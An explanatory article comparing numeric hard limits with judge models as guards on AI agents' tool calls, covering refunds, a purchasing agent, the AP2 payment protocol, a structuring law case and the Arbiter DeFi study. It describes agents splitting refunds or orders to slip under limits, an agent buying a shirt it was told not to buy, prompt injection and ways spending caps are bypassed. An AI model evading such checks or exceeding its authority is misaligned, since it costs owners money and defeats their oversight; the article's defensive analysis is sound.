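# Checking an AI agent's actions: judge models that read intent compared with numeric hard limits

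## What a guard on an AI agent checks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser, a database or a payment service. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have already spent money by mistake before anyone can step in. Developers therefore use a *guard*, which is any check that can allow, block or escalate a proposed action before it runs. Guards go by various names, including hook, policy engine and permission system. To escalate is to pass the decision to something slower or more trusted, usually a person.

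Some guards are a few lines of code that compare a number with a maximum. Others use a second language model to check whether the proposed action follows the rules and fits what the user wanted.

### From request to execution

A language model produces text and cannot move files or send money by itself, so the developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that defines the fields it accepts. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, describes this arrangement as a contract in which "the model never runs anything on its own". The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools, and the model replies with a structured request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that this request contains an identifier, the name of a tool and an input object that holds the arguments. The application runs the operation and sends the result back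 with the rest of the conversation. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

A *proposed action* is one such request, written but not yet run. The guard checks the request before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can attach a check to an event called PreToolUse, which fires at that point. The check can approve the action, block it, ask the user or change the arguments, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts its guard on the network instead. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a set-up in which the agent's tool traffic passes through a gateway, where a rule engine evaluates each request before the tool receives it.

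A guard's position matters because it can only stop actions that pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, which usually report a call to the developer's application only after the call has finished. A guard inside that application can't block such a call, but the developer can still leave the tool switched off.

### One refund, two guards

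A *hard limit* is a fixed rule that code applies to a proposed action. It is a function *h*(*a*, *s*) that returns either allow or block, where *a* is the action's fields and *s* is any totals the system has stored, such as the amount spent so far this month. The same inputs always give the same answer.

A *judge model* is a second language model that decides whether a proposed action fits the explicit constraints and the *stated intent*, meaning what the user or owner said in plain language that they want, including the purpose behind the explicit limits. Its inputs are the action, the written policy, the stated intent and the conversation so far. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the thing under evaluation, *C* is the supplied context and *ŷ* is the verdict. For a guard, *x* is the proposed action and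 *C* is the other three inputs. The hat on the *y* marks the verdict as an estimate, which can be wrong because no field in the request records what the owner meant and the judge has to infer it.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a hard limit with two requirements: only a user called John may process refunds, and refunds may not exceed $500. The policy, written in a language called Cedar, permits a call to the refund tool when the caller's username is John and the amount is below 500. If John is signed in, the policy allows the sample call in AWS's documentation, which requests a refund of $450. It does not permit a refund of exactly $500, although the stated requirement is "$500 or less", because the limit is enforced as coded, and the code has "less than 500".

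Suppose the shop's owner has told the agent to refund damaged goods but to show her anything large first. A customer wants $900 back for a damaged sofa, and the agent refunded $450 on the same order a minute ago.

| | Hard limit | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Caller (John), tool (refund), amount (450) | The same call, the written policy, the owner's instruction and the conversation |
| Test | Is the caller John, and is the amount below 500? | Does this refund fit the policy and what the owner wanted? |
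| Output | Allow | Block, with a reason: this is the second half of a $900 refund that the owner asked to see |

The right-hand column shows what a good judge would return, but only testing can show whether an actual model would return the same. The format is realistic. Claude Code lets a developer put a language model at the PreToolUse point. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the model must answer with a true-or-false field and, if the answer is false, a reason. By default, a refusal at this point ends the agent's turn, but the developer can instead have Claude Code pass the reason to the agent, which may then try something else.

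An agent that splits a $900 refund into two of $450 satisfies every written limit but defeats the owner's purpose in setting them. This is called *letter-only compliance*, and it doesn't require malice. An agent that was refused a $900 refund might try smaller amounts simply because they work.

### Why a purpose outruns a list of limits

The owner could close this gap with a running total for each order. The agent might then issue store credit through a different tool, or put the second payment on another of the customer's orders. Someone has to anticipate each of these cases and write a separate rule for it. The owner wants a person to review large payouts, but the limits check fields, and many combinations of field values can produce a large payout.

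Matching the text of a shell command is an unreliable way to tell whether the command is harmful. The worked example in Anthropic's hooks documentation is a short script that blocks any command containing "rm -rf", the Unix command that deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The script doesn't catch "rm -fr", which does the same thing, or the "find" program with its delete option. The command it blocks in the example deletes a build folder under the temporary directory, which is one of the least harmful things to delete. However, the script is meant to show how hooks work, and any command it doesn't match still goes through Claude Code's ordinary permission checks.

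A longer list of limits would sometimes be enough. If the owner's purpose is itself a number, such as losing no more than $2,000 this month, a running total captures it, and spending caps on purchasing agents work this way. A list can also secure almost any purpose by blocking almost everything. For example, an agent without a refund tool makes no improper refunds. But lists fall short when the purpose depends on what an action means and the agent still needs room to be useful. Suppose order 12345 had contained two damaged chairs at $450 each, and the owner was content for the agent to refund each chair by itself. The second refund would then be fine, yet its caller, tool, order number, amount and running total would be identical to those of the second half of the sofa refund. Any hard limit on those fields would treat the two refunds the same way, so it would get one of them wrong. The owner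 could add a field for the reason behind the refund, but filling it in truthfully would require someone's judgement.

A judge model that receives only the tool call, without the conversation, cannot tell the chairs from the sofa either. You et al. treat this as a general limit of judges that work from a fixed set of material, because the decisive evidence may be in a file, database record or web page that nobody included. One remedy is to give the judge its own tools. Claude Code has an experimental version of this, in which the checking model can read files and search the code for up to 50 turns before it answers. This gives the judge more evidence but takes longer, and the guard has to make the agent wait.

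### Two ways to be wrong

A guard that must either allow or block an action has four possible outcomes. By convention, a "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive is a blocked action that should have been allowed.

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Action should be blocked** | Correct block | False negative (a miss) |
| **Action is acceptable** | False positive (a needless block) | Correct pass |

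The *false-negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of actions the guard should block but allows (misses divided by the whole top row). The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable actions the guard blocks (needless blocks divided by the whole bottom row). The two rates have different denominators. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad (again, invented numbers), a guard that blocks 15 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980 has a miss rate of 25% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Yet 49 of its 64 alarms, about three in four, are needless. When bad actions are rare, most alarms can be needless even if the false-positive rate is low, and people who see mostly needless alarms may stop reading them.

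A stricter setting usually lowers the rate of misses and raises the rate of needless blocks. If a developer cuts the refund limit from $500 to $300, the guard stops every refund it stopped before, plus those above $300 and up to $500. Misses fall if any of these extra refunds are bad, and needless blocks rise if any are legitimate. Neither rate can move the other way. The same is true of a judge that gives each action a risk score, with the developer choosing the score above which the guard blocks. It need not be true of a judge that answers only yes or no, because that judge's strictness depends on the wording of its instructions, and a stricter prompt may change verdicts in either direction on cases the developer never considered.

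To block fewer acceptable actions while also letting fewer harmful ones through, a guard needs better information or better use of it. A judge model has an advantage over a hard limit here because it can take the user's intent into account. A guard that is unsure can also escalate the decision to a person, but this adds a wait, and the person may make the error instead. Escalation also makes guards harder to compare, because one developer may count an escalation as a block and another may leave it out of the tally.

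### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a *rule* because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard* because a court decides what it required after somebody has driven. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to settle their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the people who must guess what they require and for the adjudicator who must apply them.

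If a rule costs *D* more to draft than a standard but *c* less each time it is applied, the rule is cheaper overall once there are more than *D*/*c* cases. Agents propose actions by the thousand, which favours rules. But a judge model costs much less per decision than a court, so *c* is small and standards become affordable in places where no legal system could have used them.

Kaplow's second consideration is behaviour. If people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only later. An agent that has the $500 limit in its instructions can plan within it, but can also plan ways around it. The legal analogy is inexact here because a court applies a standard to past conduct, while a guard applies one to a proposed action before it is carried out. If the guard explains a refusal, the agent can propose something better.

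*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a command is from when someone supplies the detail, two questions that people often confuse. A 400-clause policy that code can evaluate is still a set of rules, and "refund what is fair" is still a standard, however short. So a company that turns a written policy into guards has to decide whether it can settle each clause's content beforehand, and the clause's length is a poor guide to that.

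### Judges that score and judges that block

Judge models were first used to grade generated text. Human raters were the reference for quality, but they were slow and costly and disagreed with one another, according to You et al. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE were fast, but they needed a reference text to compare a translation or summary with. A language model could grade an open-ended answer against instructions in plain language. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this method for chatbots and tested the verdicts against the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public.

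Researchers have since applied the method to agents, mostly by checking tasks after they finish. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses judge models to check the finished record of a task against them. In one case, an airline agent cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings, and a benchmark that looked only at the outcome scored this as a complete success. AgentPex flagged that the agent had never confirmed that the cancellations went through. A guard could not have caught this omission when the agent made each cancellation, because the confirmation was not yet due. But AgentPex reads the record only after the task is over, so it could not have stopped a wrong cancellation.

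Graders and guards also need different measures of performance. Someone ranking chatbots can tolerate a judge that is occasionally wrong, because the errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. A guard rules on one action at a time, and a single miss may allow a transfer that nobody can reverse. Graders are usually measured by how often they agree with human opinion, but this reveals little about a guard when bad actions are rare. In the example of 1,000 actions, a guard that allowed everything would be right 98% of the time and miss all 20 bad actions.

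## A purchasing agent with a spending cap

In this invented example, an office owner lets an agent buy supplies. Code enforces three hard limits: the vendor must be on an approved list, no purchase may exceed $500, and purchases in a calendar month may not total more than $2,000. The owner has also told the agent to buy what the office needs now and to make no lasting commitments. This instruction is the stated intent, and the code does not check purchases against it.

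The agent proposes five purchases, all from approved vendors. Each falls in a different month, so the running total starts at zero each time.

| Proposed purchase | Numeric limits | What the owner wanted |
|---|---|---|
| $480 of printer paper | Pass | Fits |
| A $1,200 printer, as three orders of $400 | Each order passes | Defeats the $500 limit |
| A $490 software licence that renews every year | Pass | A lasting commitment |
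| $490 of gift cards | Pass | Nothing the office needs now |
| $510 of toner, with every printer empty | Block | Fits, apart from the extra $10 |

The paper order is an ordinary purchase, but even judging this one requires information that isn't in the order. If the storeroom already held a year's supply, the same order would waste $480.

The printer, licence and gift card purchases all follow the letter of the limits but not their intent, each in a different way. The printer purchase is split across three orders, like the sofa refund. The licence costs $490 today and another $490 next year, but the amount field records only the first payment. The gift cards give the agent codes that it may be able to spend at shops not on the approved list, and spending them won't change the monthly total.

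Blocking the toner is the opposite error, a false positive. The toner is what the owner meant by "what the office needs now", but the code blocks it for being $10 over the limit. She did set that limit at $500, though, so a judge model that must respect explicit constraints as well as intent shouldn't approve the order either. It would be better for the guard to escalate the order so that the owner can approve the extra $10 herself. If the guard just refuses, the agent may split the toner into two orders of $255, this time in the owner's interest.

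If all five purchases arrive in one month, what the monthly limit blocks depends on their order. In the table's order, the paper and the printer bring the total to $1,680, and the code then blocks both the licence and the gift cards, because either would raise it to $2,170. In the reverse order, the code allows the gift cards, the licence and two-thirds of the printer's price, but blocks the paper.

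### Adding more rules

The owner can write a rule for each case that got through.

| Added rule | What it catches | What still gets through | What it blocks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for the same item may total at most $500 in seven days | The second $400 printer order | The printer bought as a base unit, a tray and a drum, under three item numbers | A second $300 order of paper in a busy week |
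| No gift cards | Gift cards that the vendor labels as such | Prepaid vouchers under another description | A $50 card that the owner wants for a retiring colleague |
| No recurring charges | The licence, if the order shows that it renews | A three-year support contract paid in advance | Software the office needs today, from a seller that offers only a renewing plan that the owner could cancel at once |

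The first rule is a cumulative limit, which compares a running total with a maximum. The guard allows the first $400 order because the total is still under the maximum, and blocks the second only after the office has paid a third of the printer's price. The owner must also choose the period over which the code adds up orders. An agent that places one of these printer orders every eight days stays within a seven-day limit. A 30-day limit would catch it, but would also stop an office from buying $260 of paper every fortnight.

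The other two rules depend on labels that someone else supplies. An approved stationer may well sell gift cards, which a rule about the kind of shop would miss, so the guard needs a description of each item in the basket. A flag for recurring charges works only if the seller discloses the renewal in a field that the code can read.

Each of these rules can only add to what the guard blocks, so none of them helps with the toner. Raising the limit to $550 would allow the toner, but also any other purchase up to that amount from an approved vendor. An exception for urgent orders would depend on someone truthfully marking an order as urgent, just as a refund reason field depends on someone entering the true reason. A judge model that had read the owner's sentence could in principle reject the three-year contract and accept the cancellable plan without a rule for either, but only measurement can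 show how its errors compare with those of rules alone.

### What a cap guarantees

Despite these gaps, the monthly cap guarantees a maximum loss, which no judge model can do. Let *B* be the cap and *S* the total spent so far that month. The guard allows a payment of *a* only if *S* + *a* ≤ *B*, and then adds *a* to *S*, so *S* never exceeds *B* whatever payments the agent proposes. This doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so it holds even if the agent has a bug, has believed a fraudulent web page or is deliberately stealing. The owner can lose at most $2,000 in a month and $24,000 in a year. The $500 limit alone doesn't cap the total loss, because the agent can make any number of $500 purchases.

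A spending cap only limits losses. Four batches of gift cards at $490 each would still cost the office $1,960 in a month without breaking any numeric limit. A judge model could lower the owner's expected loss, but as long as the judge sometimes makes mistakes, the worst case is still the cap.

Even this guarantee holds only under two conditions. The first is that something outside the agent enforces the cap. The guarantee fails if the $2,000 limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, or if the agent can edit the file that stores the running total.

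The second condition is that the cap counts spending by every route, including a second company card or an account with a vendor that sends an invoice at the end of the month. A less obvious route is the renewing licence, which the seller will charge to the card automatically next year. The agent proposes no action for that charge, so a guard on its tool calls never runs. A cap at the bank or card issuer would count it.

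An owner can also create a way around the cap by accident. In Dakota's payment interface, each payee has its own separate budget unless the owner sets an overall ceiling. If four vendors have budgets of $500 each, adding four more on the same terms raises what the agent can spend from $2,000 to $4,000, although nobody has changed an amount. According to its documentation, Dakota therefore requires any change that adds a payee to include a ceiling on the total amount or the number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Removing a payee is always allowed, since it can only lower the total.

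Timing can also let spending exceed the $2,000 cap. Suppose the agent has spent $1,600 and submits two $400 orders at the same moment. If the guard checks both before it records either, each seems to bring the total to exactly $2,000, so both pass and the month ends at $2,400. The guard therefore has to check and record each payment in a single step. A cap on each calendar month also lets the agent spend $2,000 on the 31st and another $2,000 on the 1st. Applying the cap to the total over the previous 30 days prevents this.

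### How a payment protocol encodes limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 tries to place spending limits with the companies that handle the payment.

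AP2 relies on the *mandate*, a tamper-evident, signed record of what a user has authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two types. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the "credential provider" (such as a digital wallet), the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Either type can be *open*, meaning it contains limits that a later purchase must satisfy, or *closed*, meaning it authorises one particular transaction.

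When the user will be away, the agent first drafts open mandates from the user's request. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. Later the agent fills a basket, the merchant signs the resulting checkout, and the agent signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key. The wallet checks the payment against the user's payment limits before releasing a payment credential, and the merchant checks the basket against the checkout limits. Any participating card network must also check the payment limits.

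All these checks are hard limits by design. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* states that validation "MUST happen in deterministic code", even when the company that validates uses a language model for other things. A judge model therefore can't serve as the check the wallet or merchant has to run. The agent's developer could still run one before the agent signs anything.

Most of the invented owner's numbers are easy to express in AP2, whose *Payment Mandate* defines a maximum for each payment, a list of permitted payees, a range of permitted dates and a budget. The budget is cumulative, and the specification requires the verifier to add each approved amount to a stored total. The total doesn't reset monthly, so the owner would sign a new $2,000 mandate each month, dated for that month. The "agent recurrence" limit sets how often the agent may use the same mandate. Setting it to weekly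 would spread the three printer orders over at least a fortnight, but would also stop the agent from buying toner on Tuesday if it had bought paper on Monday.

Agent recurrence governs how often the agent can return to the mandate. It doesn't restrict a seller's recurring charges, so the licence passes. The payment limits also have no field for a purchase's purpose or category. PayPal, describing an earlier version of the protocol with three kinds of mandate, said that users could approve product categories in advance. Version 0.2 instead lets the checkout mandate list acceptable items by identifier, with exact quantities. The basket has to match the list, which would block the gift cards. But the owner would have to know in advance exactly which products the office would need, and the list can't be spread over several checkouts. This makes it much better suited to the protocol's worked example,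 in which an agent has an hour to buy one pair of limited-edition shoes for up to $200, than to a month of office supplies.

In another example from AP2, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price and quantity are easy to encode, but the protocol leaves the agent to translate "close to the main stage" into a list of particular tickets. The agent must first repeat back to the user what it thinks it should buy. The user can then catch a mistake, but only if they know what the structured version leaves out. The office owner would see $500, $2,000 and a list of vendors, all correct, and might not notice that nothing on the screen rules out lasting commitments.

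Anyone can define a new type of limit, such as a ban on renewing charges, by publishing its fields and the procedure for evaluating it. Wallets and merchants that have not adopted the new type must treat the limit as failed, and can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person. This default is safe, but a user who adds a limit that few merchants recognise will have to approve many purchases herself.

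Even a hard limit needs careful drafting. The AP2 page defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is "100.50". It gives no unit for the budget and uses 1000.00 as the example. If one developer writes a $2,000 budget as 200000 cents and another's code reads that figure as dollars, the cap becomes $200,000.

AP2 comes close to the guarantee described above, and for the same reason. Its security section assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text, for instance on a shopping page, that the agent follows as an instruction. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to keep worst-case losses "strictly bounded". The protocol is weaker, however, when an agent uses one open mandate for several purchases at once. It makes the shopping agent's own software mainly responsible for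 preventing this. Wallets, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. An owner who relies on the cap should want the wallet itself to track the total and refuse overlapping purchases. If the mandate permits cards from two wallets, the wallets would need to share one total, so it is simplest to name a single card.

### A valid token and an instruction not to buy

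In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, an article Fortune republished from The Conversation in August, Luitel (2026) describes a hypothetical case where a cap would not help. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order through the user's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

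The cause is how websites delegate access. Many use OAuth, a standard in which an application receives an *access token*, a piece of data it presents to a service to prove it has permission. The user may have approved that permission weeks ago, for shopping in general. The retailer receives a valid token but not today's instruction, which stays with the agent company, so it completes the sale.

Unlike in the printer and gift card cases, code can easily express what the owner wanted here. "Do not buy it" is a spending cap of zero, about the simplest hard limit there is. But the limit never reaches the retailer, where the purchase happens. Either a perfect judge model at the agent company or one line of code at the checkout could have stopped the order.

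Luitel proposes that the agent company turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user approves these limits, the company signs them, and the retailer checks them before completing a sale. Every request carries a reference number for the task so that investigators can later match the records. They can also compare the limits with the user's original words to see whether the company translated the request correctly.

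Luitel acknowledges that AP2 supplies part of this. A merchant that follows the protocol must receive a checkout mandate before it completes an agent's order, and a user who only wanted a search would not have signed one. But the protocol has an error code for merchants that don't support mandates, and the purchase may then fall back to an ordinary checkout. An agent that has the user's password or a stored card could use that checkout to buy without a mandate. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

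### Splitting cash to stay under $10,000

The printer problem arose in US banking long before anyone had a purchasing agent. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Customers may exceed $10,000, so the figure is more like a threshold for escalation than a cap. Customers who wanted to avoid the report split their cash. In 1986 Congress made it illegal to *structure* a transaction, meaning to break it into smaller ones, for the purpose of evading the report. A Senate report from that year gave the example of someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's checks at different banks.

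The best-known case is *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1994. According to the decision, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino in October 1988 and had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report the payment, so he went to local banks and bought cashier's checks for $9,500 each. At some banks, he and his wife asked for two checks, one for each of them, but cancelled when staff told them that this would require a report. Those banks added the two checks together, applying a cumulative limit that worked within each bank but did not cover checks bought at other banks.

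Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports. He argued that he hadn't known this was a crime, and the penalty clause covered only people who broke the law "willfully". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, appeals courts had agreed that the government didn't have to prove that defendants knew they were committing a crime, but one of them ruled otherwise in 1993. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf, five to four.

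The majority reasoned in part that people split transactions for many reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower her chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. The Court cited an 1862 stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, which a person could lawfully avoid by writing two $10 checks. It also noted that many taxpayers make a gift of $10,000 on December 31 and another the next day to stay within a yearly allowance. This is the same gap as in the office example, but with a calendar year instead of a calendar month. The four dissenters replied that a person who knows about the reports and deliberately evades them is hardly innocent, even if he hasn't heard of the law against it.

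Eight months later, in September 1994, Congress gave the statute its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully." The current text is in the U.S. Code under *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. A prosecutor must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, but no longer has to show that he knew splitting was illegal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

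So Congress kept a number as the trigger for reports and added a test of purpose for people who try to get around it. In Kaplow's terms, it backed up a rule with something closer to a standard. As with the sofa and the chairs, the bank's records would look the same for the shopkeeper as for another shop that happened to take $9,500 every few days and whose owner had never heard of the threshold. The law applies only to the shopkeeper. In Ratzlaf's case, the evidence of purpose came from outside the transaction records. He had told the casino that he didn't want a written report, and he had cancelled his purchases whenever a bank proposed to file one. For the office agent, the equivalent evidence would be the conversation in which it decided to order the printer in three parts.

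## Rules, a judge and a hybrid compared on cryptocurrency transactions

*Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, compares the errors of judge models and rules on cryptocurrency transactions, which the office example did not do. The team tested rules alone, three kinds of judge, and a hybrid of rules and judge called Arbiter. Arbiter made far fewer errors than the others, but the same team built it and wrote the test, and few of the test cases need a judge.

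### From a request to a transaction

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is financial services that run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Arbiter covers three of these services on the Ethereum blockchain: Compound, for lending and borrowing, and Uniswap and CoW Protocol, for exchanging tokens. Users increasingly state the result they want and let software called a *solver* build the transaction. Here the solver acts as the agent, and the transaction it drafts is the proposed action.

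In one example from the paper, a user wants to swap 1,500 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, for WETH, a token that stands for Ethereum's own currency, ether. She asks for at least 0.50 WETH, a cap on fees and at most 0.5% *slippage*, which is how far the price worsens before the trade goes through. A faulty or malicious solver could write 0.48 WETH as the minimum. The exchange would accept this because 0.48 is a valid number and, as in the shirt order, the user's own limit never reaches the system that moves the money. She could lose $60 at the price her request implies, $3,000 per WETH.

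### How Arbiter checks a transaction

Arbiter first parses the request and the transaction into matching fields, such as token, amount, deadline and fee. It then runs small checks, which the paper calls nodes, each written as code or as a question to a language model. The nodes form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows show which checks must finish before others start and no chain of arrows leads back to its beginning.

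The graph for Compound has 19 nodes, 14 in code and five that use a judge model. Seven run in parallel at the start. Six of these are code and check the type of operation, the format, the computing fee, sanctions lists, lists of scam tokens, and settings that would expose the trade to exploitation. The seventh uses the judge to check whether the wording of the request is manipulative. Next, seven code nodes compare the token, amount, fee and deadline with the request, confirm that the steps are in the right order and have sufficient permissions, and check that the contract address belongs to Compound. After these checks, the judge compares the transaction as a whole with the request, looks for subtle tampering and assesses whether the user's requirements are met.

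Each node passes, fails or is skipped. Eleven of the 19 are critical. If one of these fails, Arbiter rejects the transaction regardless of the other results and skips the remaining checks. This saves calls to the language model and prevents the judge from excusing a wrong amount because the request is persuasive. All the critical nodes are code except the one that checks for manipulative wording.

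Even the intent checks are mostly code. Ten nodes in the shared design check whether the transaction matches what the user asked for, and eight of them are rules that compare fields.

### The INTENT-TX-18K dataset

To test Arbiter, Yao and colleagues built INTENT-TX-18K, a set of 18,000 pairs, each a request and a transaction. They started from 6,000 real Ethereum transactions from June 2025, 2,000 for each service, and rebuilt each in a standard form. A language model then wrote a request that each transaction would have satisfied, copying every number and token name exactly. A second model could change the request's tone, for instance to sound like a cautious saver or a professional trader, but not its numbers.

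The team made the bad pairs by changing one property of a good pair at a time. There are four families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Intent | A different token, a slightly smaller amount, looser slippage, a later deadline |
| Technical | Wrong decimal scaling, missing fields, an expired deadline, excessive fees |
| Adversarial | A look-alike contract address, a zero-amount order, a request that invites exploitation |
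| Legal | An address or token from a public sanctions list |

This produced about 24,000 candidates. A language model and human annotators removed ambiguous cases and near-duplicates, which left 4,500 pairs that a guard should accept and 13,500 that it should reject.

### Results for the five guards

The rule-only guard parses the request but checks only whether the transaction is valid for the service and the blockchain. The other three baselines use GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that also runs Arbiter's judge nodes. The single-prompt judge receives everything in one prompt and gives one verdict. The five-vote judge answers the same question five times and takes the majority. The step-by-step judge makes five calls in a row. One extracts the key elements of the request, and the other four check technical validity, legality, intent and manipulation. This judge rejects the pair if any check fails.

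These are the results on Compound. The first percentage column shows the share of acceptable pairs the guard accepted, and the next four show the shares of bad pairs it rejected.

| Guard | Acceptable | Intent | Technical | Adversarial | Legal | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-only | 67.52% | 35.84% | 41.42% | 32.23% | 100% | 44.13% | 0.001 |
| Single-prompt judge | 61.48% | 85.96% | 51.86% | 51.78% | 33.33% | 64.27% | 2.2 |
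| Five-vote judge | 44.19% | 86.67% | 57.69% | 71.43% | 54.35% | 69.73% | 7.1 |
| Step-by-step judge | 66.16% | 71.60% | 50.21% | 55.15% | 40.00% | 61.66% | 6.7 |
| Hybrid (Arbiter) | 99.56% | 95.52% | 93.71% | 100% | 100% | 97.38% | 5.7 |

The rules and the single-prompt judge miss different kinds of violations. Code can easily check an address against a sanctions list, but the single-prompt judge caught only a third of the legal violations. This may be partly because it received the request, the transaction and the service's documentation but apparently no sanctions list. The step-by-step judge did have such lists and still missed 60% of these cases. The single-prompt judge flagged most transactions that didn't match the request, which the rule-only guard was hardly designed to detect.

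Arbiter's accuracy was 96.20% on CoW and 99.85% on Uniswap. The best judge-only baseline reached 61.70% and 72.53%, and rules alone reached 83.15% and 66.08%.

Those accuracy figures need a yardstick. If the test pairs have the same mix as the dataset, a guard that rejects everything is right 75% of the time, which beats every judge-only baseline on all three services. The reported figures for Compound and CoW do fit a test in which about 76% of pairs are bad. From this one can work out each guard's false-positive and miss rates, which don't depend on the mix:

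| Guard | Compound: false positives | Compound: misses | CoW: false positives | CoW: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rule-only | 32% | 63% | 49% | 7% |
| Single-prompt judge | 39% | 35% | 71% | 28% |
| Five-vote judge | 56% | 20% | 42% | 37% |
| Step-by-step judge | 34% | 40% | 8% | 50% |
| Hybrid (Arbiter) | 0.4% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

If a guard blocked a fixed share of transactions at random, the share of acceptable transactions it blocked and the share of bad ones it accepted would add up to 100%. The single-prompt judge's rates on CoW add up to 99%. It accepted 29% of the acceptable orders and 28% of the bad ones, so its verdicts gave the user almost no information about which orders were bad. The rules were nearly as uninformative on Compound, where their rates add up to 95%. Arbiter's rates add up to 3% and 11%, and the choice of measure doesn't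 account for such a large gap.

The five-vote row is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets, but every percentage for this judge on CoW fits a sample of 47 pairs, of which 12 were acceptable and one was a legal violation. The reported 100% on legal violations would then rest on one correct answer.

Even Arbiter's 9% false-positive rate on CoW would be a nuisance in practice, where most orders are acceptable. In the earlier mix of 1,000 actions with 20 bad ones, Arbiter would block nearly all of the 20, along with about 92 acceptable orders.

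### Why five steps scored lower than one prompt

The step-by-step judge had lower accuracy than the single prompt on Compound (61.66% against 64.27%) and on CoW (60.10% against 61.45%), although it made five times as many calls. Yao and colleagues attribute this to cascading errors. Each call receives a summary of the previous ones, and no code checks the facts along the way, so if an early call misreads a token's decimals or wrongly approves an address, later calls build on the mistake.

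This is plausible, but the step-by-step judge lost accuracy because it missed more violations, especially of intent, where its catch rate on CoW fell from 75% to 49%. It accepted more good pairs than the single prompt did on both services, and on CoW the share rose from 29% to 92%. That is surprising because a single failed check rejects the pair, so false alarms should add up across checks. If each of four checks wrongly failed 10% of good pairs independently, the judge would reject 34% of them. Early mistakes seem to have led the judge to miss real problems more often than to report false ones.

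The step-by-step judge's accuracy is also lower partly because three-quarters of the test pairs are bad, which favours a judge that rejects a lot. With equal numbers of good and bad pairs, the two judges would score about the same on Compound, and on CoW the step-by-step judge would score about 71%, compared with 50% for the single prompt. So the results don't show that splitting a judgement into steps makes it worse.

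### Numbers and addresses

On Uniswap, the single-prompt judge caught every intent violation but only 30% of technical ones. Many technical violations involve details that language models handle badly. For example, token contracts store amounts as whole numbers with a fixed number of implied decimal places, six for USDC and eighteen for WETH. If a solver encodes a minimum of 0.5 WETH with USDC's six places, the result is 500,000 units, or half a trillionth of a WETH, which is effectively no minimum. Code can find this error with one multiplication, while a judge has to count zeros in a long string of digits.

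*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes part of models' difficulty with numbers to tokenisation, the step that splits text into the pieces a model processes. The splits depend on how often character sequences occur in the training text, not on place value, which is one reason models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, notes that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still get the encoding or units wrong. A judge that reads the agent's sound reasoning could easily approve the faulty transaction.

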